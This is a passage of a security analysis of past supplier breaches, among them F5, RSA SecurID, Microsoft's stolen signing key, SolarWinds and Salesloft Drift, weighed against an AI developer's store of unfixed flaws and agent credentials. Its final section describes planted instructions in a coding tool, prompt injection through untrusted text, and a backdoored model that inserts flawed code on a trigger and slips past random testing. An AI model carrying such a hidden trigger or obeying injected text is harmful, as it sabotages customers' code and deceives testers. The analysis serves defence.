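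F5 also said it had found no sign that the intruder had altered its source code or the process that turns the code into finished products. Two outside security firms, NCC Group and IOActive, reviewed this conclusion and agreed. But the intruder had been inside the development environment, where any tampering would have started.

Most of what is known about the break-in comes from unnamed people. Claims Journal (2025), reprinting a Bloomberg story, reports that F5 told customers the hackers had entered in late 2023 through F5's own software, which its staff had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet. That would put them inside for more than a year and a half. SecurityWeek gives a more cautious figure of at least 12 months. Techzine's *Hackers were two years inside F5*, which also relies on Bloomberg, reports that they stayed inactive for months so that F5 would delete its old logs. If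 so, F5, unlike Mozilla, could not reconstruct what the hackers had read.

The case against China is plausible but unproved in public. F5 has blamed a nation-state but has not named it. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5* (2025) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the hackers were Chinese and worked for the state. F5 also sent customers a guide to finding malware called Brickstorm, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The theft closely resembles the work of a Chinese espionage group that Mandiant, Google's security firm, links to Brickstorm. The group steals source code from technology suppliers, searches it for flaws and uses them to attack the suppliers' customers.

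#### The emergency directive

F5 disclosed the intrusion on October 15, 67 days after discovering it. On September 12, the US Department of Justice had approved a delay, which US rules allow when disclosure could endanger national security or public safety. By October, F5 had fixes ready. *Threat Brief*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, counts 45 flaws that F5 disclosed that quarter, up from six the quarter before. The increase suggests F5 was hurrying to fix whatever flaws the intruder had seen.

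F5 had a good reason to wait, because an announcement in August would have prompted other attackers to look for flaws in BIG-IP while customers had no patch to install. But a warning would also have let customers limit access to their systems and search for intruders during those 67 days. The delay relied on the thief making little use of the flaws in the meantime.

CISA issued an emergency directive, *ED 26-01* (2025), on the day of the announcement. According to Daily Security Review's *F5 Admits Hackers Stole BIG-IP Source Code and Undisclosed Vulnerabilities*, federal civilian agencies had to list their BIG-IP devices, check whether the controls could be reached from the internet, install F5's updates by October 22 and report back by October 29. CISA was worried about the source code as well as the list of flaws. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) quotes CISA's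 warning that the code could give the intruder "a technical advantage".

A week after the announcement, F5 counted 24,000 downloads of the repaired versions. In *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), F5's chief information security officer admitted that the company's "controls were uneven". F5 had improved its patching and monitoring and planned to pay outside researchers who found flaws in its products.

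#### Whether anyone used what the intruder took

In October 2025 F5 said, based on the logs it still had, that it had seen no attacks using the stolen flaws. At the time, the NCSC had no indication that the theft had led to break-ins at customers.

In March 2026, F5 announced that attackers were exploiting CVE-2025-53521, one of the flaws it had disclosed on October 15, to run programs on BIG-IP without logging in. The flaw had at first seemed only to let an attacker make BIG-IP stop working. The Hacker News' *F5 BIG-IP APM Exploitation* (2026) reports that F5 did not say who was responsible. CISA gave agencies until March 30 to install the fix. Benjamin Harris, head of the security company watchTowr, said some customers had probably put it off because the flaw was first rated as mild. In April, more than 14,000 vulnerable systems were still exposed to the internet, according to ThaiCERT's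 *Over 14,000 F5 BIG-IP APM Systems Exposed Online, at Risk of RCE* (2026), which cites the Shadowserver Foundation, a group that scans the internet for insecure systems.

Nobody has shown that the flaw used in these attacks was among those the intruder read about. The attackers could instead have learned of it from the October patch, since comparing software before and after a repair often reveals what was wrong. The date of the first attack would help settle this, because an attack before October 15 could not have come from studying the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) notes that F5's advisory does not give that date.

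The episode weakens one of F5's assurances. In October the company said it knew of no undisclosed critical flaws, but one of the flaws it disclosed that day later turned out to be critical. An AI developer with thousands of unfixed flaws on its list will also misjudge the severity of some, and may leave a dangerous one among the last to be fixed.

Attackers were already exploiting another flaw in the same product when F5 fixed it in September 2026. The flaw put more than 15,000 installations at risk, according to *F5 fixes actively exploited zero-day flaw in BIG-IP APM* (Constantin, 2026). There is no public evidence that attackers found it using the stolen code, but the suspicion is hard to dismiss because stolen code, unlike a stolen list of flaws, can yield new flaws for as long as the product still uses it. AI models that are good at finding flaws make old stolen code more useful than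 it was in 2025.

### Leaks by people with permission

Peter Williams stole exploit components from his own employer, and better passwords would not have stopped him. He was the general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the US government and a few allies. According to Lawfare, he had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and admitted taking eight components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker. The broker advertises that it resells such tools to customers including the Russian government.

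On February 24, 2026, a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and ordered the forfeiture of $1.3 million, a house and other property. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the employer's loss at $35 million and the agreed price at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. CyberScoop reports that the US Treasury also imposed sanctions on the broker.

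Williams admitted the thefts and sales, but what the buyers did with the tools is not public. The US attorney said the tools "would have allowed Russia to access millions of digital devices", which describes what they could do. The announcement does not identify the products the tools worked against or state whether anyone warned their makers.

The broker offered up to $4 million for eight components, or as much as $500,000 each. If one in a hundred of the 4,458 reported flaws in Anthropic's backlog could fetch that price, together they would be worth about $22 million. This estimate is generous because finished exploits sell for more than descriptions of flaws, and prices would fall if dozens came up for sale at once, but it gives an idea of what a dishonest employee at an AI developer might hope to earn. The broker's contracts with Williams also included regular payments for continued support,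 so a seller who stayed at the company could keep earning.

The suspected leak at Microsoft involves many more people. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives selected security firms early information about flaws so that they can protect their customers. In May 2025 a researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest in Berlin. Microsoft then sent MAPP members information about the flaw three times between June 24 and July 7, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. ProPublica reports that, by Microsoft's analysis, Chinese hackers were attacking SharePoint as early as July 7, and that the company released a patch on July 8. The patch did not fully solve the problem. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reports that more than 400 organisations were affected, including the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons.

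Microsoft began to investigate whether a MAPP member had passed on the details, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. The dates are suspicious because the first attackers can't have learned about the flaw by studying the patch, which did not yet exist. But they could have found the flaw themselves, perhaps after hearing that someone had broken into SharePoint at the contest. Microsoft itself found that Chinese groups carried out attacks, but a leak from MAPP is still only suspected.

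Microsoft restricted the programme anyway. Firms in countries that make companies report flaws to the government, including China, now receive a general written description without sample attack code (Paganini, 2025, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*). The restriction is sensible even if nobody leaked, because an honest firm in such a country may have to hand over what it learns. But with less detail, these firms will find it harder to protect their customers. Anthropic and Gold Eagle face the same trade-off whenever they decide how much detail to give an outside firm.

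### How an AI developer's store compares

Anthropic's store of unfixed flaws is much larger than any stolen store whose size is known. The table compares the stolen stores with the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by November 2026 and that had no known patch.

| Holder | Unfixed flaws | Time to repair | Whose software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2013 | Unknown | Probably months | Its own |
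| Mozilla, 2015 | 10 severe | Under a week to 335 days | Its own |
| F5, 2025 | Unknown, perhaps dozens | 67 days or more for those the intruder saw before discovery and F5 fixed in October | Its own |
| Trenchant, 2022–2025 | 8 exploit components | Unknown | Other makers' |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 4,458 reported | Nearly four years to clear at the recent rate | Many open-source projects' |

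Comparing the counts somewhat overstates the difference. Some of Anthropic's reports may be false alarms, and the flaws are spread across many programs, some little used. Everything the intruder learned at F5 concerned one family of products that protects the networks of governments and large companies, so a spy might well prefer two dozen flaws there to a thousand elsewhere.

An AI developer would find it harder than F5 did to respond to a theft of unfixed flaws. The flaws stolen from F5 were in its own products, so its engineers could write all the repairs and release them on one day. CISA could then tell every agency to look for devices from one company. An AI developer holds details of flaws in many makers' products and cannot repair most of them itself, so it would have to warn hundreds of overstretched maintainers at once. Its models could draft patches, but the maintainers would still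 need to test and release them.

Warning the public would be just as difficult. Naming the affected programs would show other attackers where to look, but users couldn't act on a warning that left out the names. Many of the programs are also components of other products. A hospital can find out whether it owns a BIG-IP device, but it may not know which open-source components are in the medication software it buys from Northgate, the hypothetical supplier. Trenchant is the closer precedent because it also held flaws in other companies' products. However, it had a commercial reason to leave them unfixed, while Anthropic is trying to get the flaws it holds repaired.

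The cases also suggest that a thief could do worse than copy a list once. The intruders at Mozilla and F5 could read new entries for a year or more, and Williams kept stealing for three years. Someone who read Anthropic's reports for a year at the recent rate of 650 a month would see about 7,800 new ones on top of the existing backlog. Faster repair would shorten how long each flaw stayed useful, but the thief would keep getting new ones until someone noticed. Detailed logs of who opens which entry, kept for years and stored where an intruder can't delete them, would help a developer notice a theft sooner and decide which flaws to repair first.

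A thief might also publish the flaws, and criminals could then start using them before most maintainers had released a patch. Menn recalls that someone stole a stockpile of hacking tools from the NSA and published it, and that other attackers then used it in the WannaCry attacks, which hit British hospitals. By contrast, a spy agency that wanted to keep using Anthropic's list would have strong reason to keep it secret, so the public might never learn of the damage.

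## Stolen keys at RSA in 2011 and Microsoft in 2023

A thief with the right key can log in like a legitimate user, while one with a list of unfixed flaws still has to break into each target. In 2011 intruders stole secrets behind the login devices that RSA, an American security company, sold to governments, banks and defence contractors. In 2023 a Chinese group used a key stolen from Microsoft to read US officials' email. In both cases a break-in at the supplier exposed its customers, who could neither see nor prevent it.

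### How a SecurID token worked

RSA's main product, SecurID, was a small device called a token that people carried on a keychain. Its screen showed a six-digit number that changed about once a minute. An employee needed both a password and the current number to log in, so a thief could not get in with a stolen password alone.

Each token contained a long random number, called its seed, which RSA programmed at the factory. According to lecture slides from Boston University, the token used a mathematical function to calculate each login code from the seed, the time and its serial number. The server that checked the login had a copy of the seed, so it could calculate the same code and compare the two. It is practically impossible to work out the seed from the codes, but anyone who has the seed can calculate every code the token will show.

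RSA needed the seeds to make the tokens and set up its customers' servers. It could have deleted its copies afterwards, but it kept a database of them, known inside the company as token records, according to Computerwoche's *Is it time for RSA to open up about SecurID hack?*. One likely reason is that customers who lost their own records would otherwise have needed new tokens for all their staff. But the database also meant that one theft could weaken the logins of thousands of organisations. The thief would still need each user's password and have to work out which token the user carried.

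### The theft from RSA

The intruders got into RSA with an email. Schneier's *Details of the RSA Hack* cites the security company F-Secure's finding that the email pretended to come from a recruiting website and asked the reader, in one line, to open an attached file. The file was a spreadsheet, blank except for an "X", with malicious code hidden inside. In *Season 3 / Episode 117* of the podcast Malicious Life, former RSA executive Sam Curry recalls that the code installed a well-known program for controlling computers remotely. The intruders then gained wider permissions and moved through the network.

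In mid-March 2011 an RSA employee noticed unusual data leaving the company and shut down production. Intruders had already taken about half of a file of SecurID secrets. The file was encrypted, but RSA did not know whether they also had the decryption key. In Malicious Life's *Season 3 / Episode 116*, Curry recalls someone at a meeting of senior managers pointing out that no law or contract required RSA to tell anyone. Art Coviello, who ran the company, overruled the objection. RSA announced the theft on March 17, 21 hours after confirming it, whereas F5 took 67 days to disclose its breach in 2025. But RSA's announcement said only that the intruders had taken certain information about SecurID.

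On June 2, RSA confirmed that the stolen information had been "an element of an attempted broader attack" on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, as IT Pro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011) reports. Lockheed said it had stopped the intruders before they reached any customer, programme or employee data, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*.

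Accounts conflict on what else the thieves did. In *Written Testimony* to Congress that October, Coviello (2011) said he knew of one attack that had used the stolen information, and that it had failed. Five months later, in *Statement of General Keith B. Alexander*, Alexander (2012), who led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, told senators that intruders had breached the systems of some SecurID users outside the Defense Department. Curry now believes that the thieves never got the decryption key and that the breach was "probably a non-event". His reason is that they came back five weeks later, apparently to look for the key.

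Curry's view seems to conflict with RSA's statement about Lockheed, unless the attackers used other information from the same theft. He also has a reputation to protect, and he made these remarks on a podcast produced with his new employer. Alexander had access to secret intelligence, but he was also defending his command's budget. The theft probably helped in at least one attack, and it may have helped in others that the public never heard about.

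#### Tokens, cost and suspects

RSA had shipped about 40 million tokens. It never said how many seeds were in the stolen half of the file, so 40 million is the most that could have been affected. Cyber Command had every RSA token in the Defense Department replaced, and Alexander reported no related intrusions there. RSA's offer of replacements was narrower, meant for customers protecting intellectual property and corporate networks.

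EMC (2011), RSA's parent company, recorded a special charge of $66.3 million for the second quarter. That is less than $2 for each token RSA had shipped, which suggests that RSA replaced only a fraction of them. The charge excludes whatever customers spent. RSA's revenue that quarter was 13% higher than a year earlier, so customers did not immediately rush to leave, even though RSA had lost secrets they were paying it to protect.

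Alexander told the senators that China was responsible, Dark Reading reports. He added that if China could do this to RSA, almost all companies were vulnerable, according to Breaking Defense (2012). He gave no public evidence. Curry says RSA watched two groups, both from China, one of which had hacked the other. The first clue was that one group's office hours were about 12 hours apart from RSA's in Massachusetts, which fits China but also several of its neighbours.

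### How a stolen Microsoft key opened government mailboxes

When someone logs in to Microsoft's online email, the login system checks who they are and issues a digital pass (also called a token, though it is data and not a device). The login system signs the pass with a secret number called a signing key. The mail system checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone who has the key can therefore create a valid pass in another person's name without that person's password or phone.

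The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest account of the theft. The Board was a panel of officials and private experts set up in 2022 to investigate major cyber incidents for the US government. It found that Storm-0558, a group it linked to the Chinese state, had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016.

The key should not have worked on government email. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021, but it was replacing such keys by hand, and it stopped doing so that year after the process contributed to a major outage. The key was also meant only for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, but Microsoft's software for checking passes did not properly distinguish consumer keys from those for organisations. With the old key and this flaw, Storm-0558 could open almost any mailbox in the world on Exchange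 Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations.

The group used the key to open mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. There is no public total for all the victims, and British investigators could not tell how many messages the group took from organisations in the United Kingdom. The key could have opened far more mailboxes, but Microsoft thinks the group chose its targets carefully to avoid being noticed.

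The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that looked for programs reading mailboxes in unusual ways. It went off on June 16, 2023, a day after staff saw the first oddities and about a month after the intrusion began. The alert relied on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence, which the Commerce Department did not have. Commerce learned of the intrusion from Microsoft a week after the alert and had no earlier logs to examine, because Microsoft had never collected them.

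Microsoft took about ten days to work out that the intruders were using the stolen key to forge access tokens. It cancelled the key, and Storm-0558 almost immediately went back to sending phishing emails. Telling the victims took longer, and some of them mistook Microsoft's warnings for spam. Bacon found his suspicious and changed his password without using the link.

### What the Board found, and what Microsoft could not explain

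Microsoft does not know how or when the group got the key. Its investigators examined 46 theories, including one involving a quantum computer. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump (a copy of a computer's memory made when a program fails) and that the intruders had reached the dump through an engineer's account in 2021. By November it had told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It did not correct the public statement until March 12, 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it.

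A company that doesn't know how a thief got in can't be sure that it has closed the way in, or that the thief took only one key. For six months, Microsoft's customers believed the company had answered both questions.

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It compared Microsoft with competitors that had learned from a Chinese campaign against Google and others in 2009. Google recorded many of the passes it issued, so that it could reject one it had never issued, and changed its keys automatically where it could. Oracle gave each customer a separate key pair. Investigators have since linked Storm-0558 to both the 2009 campaign and the RSA theft, so Microsoft had had more than a decade to prepare for this kind of attacker.

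The comparison relies largely on what Microsoft's competitors told the Board in private, but the case against Microsoft doesn't depend on that comparison. Microsoft left a seven-year-old key in use, had no alarm to alert staff to old keys, and learned of the theft from a customer.

### The Russian intrusion into Microsoft's email

In January 2024, while the Board was still at work, Microsoft disclosed that another group had read some of its corporate email. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the US government attributes it to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The group had guessed the password of an old test account that did not require a second proof of identity. In March, Microsoft said the intruders had also reached some of its source code and internal systems.

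Some of the stolen emails contained passwords and other secrets that customers had sent to Microsoft. In April, CISA ordered affected federal agencies to search their correspondence with the company and reset any credentials that the Russians might have seen. These secrets had accumulated in mailboxes that, unlike RSA's seed database, were not designed to store them. An AI developer's support tickets and chat records could contain similar secrets, since people often paste passwords into both.

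### A supplier the government could not easily leave

The Board's recommendations indicate how little the US government could require of Microsoft. The Board proposed that Microsoft's leaders "consider" postponing new features until security improved. It wanted cloud companies to report suspected attacks by foreign states even where no rule required it. It also asked CISA to check each year which protections the main cloud companies were using, and to publish the results, including any refusal to answer. The allowance for refusals suggests that CISA could not compel answers.

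The government did have influence as a customer, because it can set contract terms and it approves cloud services for federal use. But a threat to switch suppliers is only credible if the customer can switch. The Defense Department could replace its RSA tokens because they were separate devices. A whole department's email, documents and logins are much harder to move, and the Board did not recommend that agencies leave Microsoft. The Pentagon later needed more than six months to move most of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, which had been a supplier for far less time than Microsoft.

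Spreading the work among more suppliers might not have prevented the theft. The hackers behind the 2009 campaign had broken into Google too. Microsoft's competitors were better protected by 2023 because they had rebuilt their login systems, and the government had no power to make Microsoft do the same.

#### What changed at Microsoft, and what became of the Board

Microsoft fixed the flaw in its checking software and replaced its other signing keys. In November 2023 it announced a larger programme, the Secure Future Initiative. It also stopped charging extra for the kind of log that had exposed the intrusion. In 2024 it linked part of its senior leaders' pay to security. That September it reported that it stored its signing keys in dedicated hardware and changed them automatically, which addresses the Board's most specific criticisms. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, credits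 Microsoft with "significant effort" to repair old weaknesses. Robert Joyce was a member of the Board, so his view is better evidence than Microsoft's own announcements, but he wrote in April 2024, before much of the work was done.

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board. The dismissals ended the Board's investigation into how a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon got into American telephone companies. Unlike an air accident investigator, the Board could not compel a company to give evidence, but it still got Microsoft to correct a false account that customers had relied on for half a year. If an AI developer lost a key for reasons it could not explain, customers would need someone to question it as the Board questioned Microsoft.

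### What a master key would be at an AI developer

The closest match to these stolen keys is the credentials that customers give to AI agents. Suppose that Northgate, the hypothetical maker of medication software, lets a developer's agent read its email and edit its code. If the agent works overnight on the developer's machines, the developer probably has to store a credential that opens both systems. A thief who copied every customer's stored credentials could enter all of those customers' systems, including Northgate's. Thieves did much the same in 2025 with access tokens held by Drift, a sales chatbot.

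Such a collection resembles RSA's seed database more than Microsoft's signing key, because it consists of many small keys. The closest equivalent to Microsoft's key would be a secret that the developer uses to prove to customers' systems that a request comes from its agent. Model weights are valuable to a thief, but they are not a key, because copying them does not give access to anyone's email.

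| Secret | What it opens | What else a thief needs | Who can shut the thief out |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA's seeds | Accounts protected by SecurID | The user's password, and knowledge of which token the user carries | RSA and the customer, by replacing tokens |
| Microsoft's signing key | Almost any Exchange Online mailbox | Little more than the target's identity | Microsoft |
| Credentials stored for AI agents | Whatever each customer has allowed | Often nothing | The customer or the developer |
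| A secret that identifies a developer's agents | Potentially every system that trusts it | Depends on the customer's other checks | The developer, or each customer by refusing the agent |

The analogy is weak in several places. No public evidence shows that any AI developer has a single key that opens as much as the one stolen from Microsoft. Customers decide what an agent may open, and many credentials expire within hours or work only from approved machines. Northgate could cancel its agent's access within minutes of learning of a theft, whereas RSA's customers had to wait for new devices. Some partners, such as Los Alamos, run the models on their own computers and need not give the developer any credentials.

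An AI developer's customers may find intrusions harder to spot than Microsoft's customers did. The State Department detected Storm-0558 because a program was reading mailboxes in an unusual way. An agent that sorts email may routinely open thousands of messages a day, so a thief using its credential would be much harder to notice. The customer would need to know which task each action belonged to, and the developer may be the only one with that record.

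Several of the Board's remedies would also apply to agents. A developer could use a separate key for each customer, so that a stolen key would give access to only one company, and change the keys often. If keys changed every month, a thief could use a stolen one for about two weeks on average. If Storm-0558 took Microsoft's key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, monthly changes would have made the key useless long before May 2023.

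The Board also recommended that cloud companies log every access to their signing keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires. An AI developer could do the same for its customers' credentials, and this would cost little compared with running the models.

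## SolarWinds and Salesloft Drift, two suppliers used to reach their customers

In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes software for managing computer networks. In August 2025 thieves targeted customers of Salesloft, an American maker of sales software, by stealing the digital keys that its AI chatbot, Drift, used to open those customers' records. AI developers are vulnerable to both kinds of attack because they sell models and coding tools that customers use to build software, and agents that log in to customers' systems.

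### The tampered Orion update

SolarWinds' main product, Orion, lets technical staff monitor all of an organisation's servers and network equipment from one screen. It needs broad access to those machines and often stores passwords for them.

By SolarWinds' account, intruders were in its network by September 2019, though the company never established for certain how they got in. They were after the build system, the computers that turn programmers' source code into a finished product. That autumn they practised by inserting harmless code into Orion, and in February 2020 they installed a program that waited for each new build to begin. It then replaced one source file with a version containing a hidden way in and restored the original once the build finished, so SolarWinds' programmers could read their source code and see nothing wrong.

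SolarWinds signed the finished update, as it did every release. A valid signature shows that a file came from the supplier and hasn't been changed since it was signed. Both were true of the tampered update, so customers' computers accepted it. The first tampered version went out in late March 2020. According to CISA's *Guidance on Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), the intruders added malicious code to several versions. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed one.

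The hidden code did nothing for up to two weeks, which helped it get past anyone testing the update. It then sent the intruders a short message that identified the organisation's network. In most cases they went no further. When an organisation interested them, they installed more tools and moved on to its login systems and Microsoft email.

### About 100 victims out of 18,000

In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies as victims. The agencies included the Treasury and the Departments of Justice, Energy and Homeland Security. The count includes some victims that weren't Orion customers. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* describes the tampered file as one of several ways the attackers gained access, and the agency's acting director said that about 30% of known victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds.

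The intruders therefore pursued about 0.6% of the 18,000 organisations they could have entered, so the number of downloads overstates the number of serious break-ins more than a hundredfold. But it is the better guide to what the intruders could have done. If they had wanted to destroy data, they could have started with thousands of networks at once. Russian military hackers did something like this in 2017, when they used an update to a Ukrainian accounting program to spread NotPetya, which wiped computers around the world. Each of the 18,000 organisations also had to find out whether the intruders had pursued it.

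The intruders probably stopped at about 100 partly to stay hidden and partly because breaking into a large network takes skilled people weeks of work. AI agents are reducing that work. In October 2026 attackers misused the access of a backup service from the IT software company ConnectWise to customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, reports that the attackers' AI agents reached more than 2,250 customer environments, making 2,900 login attempts a minute. In some of them the agents then changed credentials and privileges so that the attackers could return.

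The 2,250 figure again measures reach, and Microsoft did not say how many customers were compromised. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that most of the group's wider targeting failed, but that in several cases the group gained privileged access in less than three hours. If agents had let the SolarWinds intruders follow up on even a tenth of their 18,000 openings, there would have been 1,800 victims. The share of exposed customers who were harmed in past attacks is therefore a poor guide to the next one.

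### How FireEye found the operation

FireEye, a security company that investigated break-ins for governments and large firms, was one of the chosen victims. Its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone for logging in to an employee's account. They asked the employee, who knew nothing about it.

On December 8, 2020, FireEye announced that intruders had stolen the "Red Team" tools it used to test customers' defences by imitating real attackers. DW reports that the intruders mainly looked for information about FireEye's government customers, and that the company had seen no sign that they took customer data. FireEye published ways to detect and block the tools, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that the company knew of no case in which anyone had used them.

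The tools stolen from FireEye were less dangerous than the NSA's, which other states had used in attacks that cost over $10 billion. *FireEye Hacked* (Schneier, 2020) quotes a press account explaining that FireEye had built its tools largely from malware already seen in earlier attacks, whereas the NSA makes its own. The theft did the intruders more harm than good, because FireEye traced the break-in to its Orion server, took the update apart and found the hidden code. It published its findings on December 13, and *Hack reveals wider campaign by foreign intelligence service* (Ashdown) describes how they exposed an operation against US government networks as well.

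By then the operation had been running for almost nine months, and others had seen parts of it. Wired later reported that the Justice Department had noticed odd traffic from a trial copy of Orion in May 2020. Palo Alto Networks blocked an attack on its own Orion server that autumn, but no one traced either incident to the tampered update at the time.

The intruders targeted several other companies that sell security products. They read some of Microsoft's source code. At Mimecast, which protects email, they stole a certificate that connected some of its customers to Microsoft 365. They tried and failed to read CrowdStrike's email through a reseller of Microsoft's software. Malwarebytes did not use Orion, but the intruders read some of its internal email by misusing an application that had permission to open its mailboxes.

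### The government's response

On the day FireEye published its findings, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected Orion products, according to NYU's *CISA Reports APT Compromise of Government Agencies*. This did not remove intruders who had already moved elsewhere in a network, and CISA warned that removing them would be "highly complex and challenging".

On April 15, 2021, the US government formally attributed the operation to the SVR, the Russian foreign intelligence service whose hackers later read Microsoft's corporate email. It expelled ten Russian diplomatic staff and sanctioned six Russian technology companies. Russia denied involvement. In May, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which called for security standards for software sold to the government and created the Cyber Safety Review Board. The order required the Board to examine SolarWinds first, but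 it began with a flaw in a different program and never produced a full review of the case.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds in 2023, alleging that it had misled investors about its security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. The government's most lasting response was therefore to use its power as a software buyer.

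### What the Drift tokens opened

Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors. They also connected it to other systems, often Salesforce, where many firms keep their customer records and technical support requests. An employee logs in to Salesforce and approves the connection once, and Salesforce then issues an access token. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) describes such a token as a digital key that lets one application reach a firm's data on another service without a password. Many connections also have a refresh token, which the application uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. The connection may keep working for months, even if the employee forgets about it.

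Drift's systems held these tokens for all its connected customers. The Record reports that an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, from March to June 2025. The intruder copied code and added a guest user, then got into Drift's cloud storage and took the tokens. In September CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

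Between August 8 and August 18, the thieves used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's investigators (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), found that the thieves searched the copied data for passwords and for keys to cloud services. The thieves also opened a very small number of Google email accounts, all connected to Drift by their owners. Salesforce itself had no flaw, and the tokens worked as designed.

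Cloudflare (2025) published the most detailed account by any victim. The thieves entered its Salesforce account on August 12 and spent several days learning how much data it held and how fast they could copy it. On August 17 they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the copying. Salesloft cancelled the tokens on August 20, but Cloudflare did not learn it was a victim until August 23.

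The theft also exposed Cloudflare's customers, some of whom had pasted passwords or keys into their support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all, and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. The thieves did not reach Cloudflare's network or services. They also took business contacts and details of support cases from Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, two other security companies, according to RH-ISAC's *Salesloft Drift AI Abused for Further Attacks on Salesforce Environments*. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise* also lists SpyCloud and Tanium among the affected companies.

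The thieves seem to have taken less from each Drift customer than the Russians took from each agency they chose, but they could take it much faster. A tampered Orion update gave the intruders only a starting point inside a network, whereas a Drift token opened the records directly, so a simple program could copy them from one company after another. The number of organisations the attackers could reach is therefore a better estimate of the number of victims for Drift than for SolarWinds, though some of Google's 700 may have lost nothing.

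There is no public evidence that a state was behind the attack, although Cloudflare called it sophisticated. Google labelled the group UNC6395, named no country and judged the thefts opportunistic. Microsoft (2026) found that the methods overlapped with those commonly associated with ShinyHunters, a name used by criminals who steal data and demand money for it. This overlap does not identify the thieves, but it points towards crime more than espionage.

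#### The same method again

Attackers repeated the method within months. In November 2025 they used connections belonging to Gainsight, another software supplier, to enter several companies' Salesforce accounts. In June 2026 attackers used an old credential to enter Klue, which gathers information about its customers' competitors, and took the tokens stored there. At least five security companies lost data, including Tanium, a victim of the Drift theft ten months earlier. Poireault reports that another customer, ReliaQuest, noticed the attackers first and alerted Klue.

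A thief who uses a supplier's access is hard to detect. Microsoft found that the activity often looked identical to normal use because it came through an application the customer had approved, and that alarms designed to catch suspicious logins often missed it. Okta, which sells login systems, said the Drift thieves tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account but failed because Okta accepted Drift's connection only from approved internet addresses.

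### A model with a hidden instruction

Coding models and the tools that deliver them are the AI products most like Orion. In 2025, an attacker planted instructions in one such tool, Amazon Q Developer. Outsiders may not need to alter the tool. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) describes how a version of Anthropic's Claude Code that works inside GitHub could expose a project's secrets when it read untrusted text.

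A tampered coding tool is ordinary software, so specialists could find the change as FireEye did, by taking the program apart and reading it. A tampered model is much harder to examine because its weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. A customer who receives the weights can check that they match the file the developer approved. Like Orion's signature, a match shows that nobody changed the file on the way, but it doesn't reveal tampering that happened before the developer approved it.

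Testers therefore have to judge a model mainly by its behaviour, and a hidden instruction can stay inactive until a particular signal appears. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the year in its prompt was 2023 and to insert flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

Suppose a signal appears in one prompt in a million. A tester who tries 100,000 random prompts has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance. The tester must then also notice that the resulting code is unsafe. An attacker could choose a signal that random testing would almost never produce, such as the name of an internal file at Northgate, the hypothetical maker of medication software.

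Customers also have less to examine when the model runs on the developer's machines. Every Orion customer had a copy of the tampered update, so one alert victim could analyze it and warn the other 18,000. A company that rents a model over the internet sees only the model's answers. An attacker who controlled the service could send altered answers to one customer and normal ones to everyone else, and only the developer could detect it.

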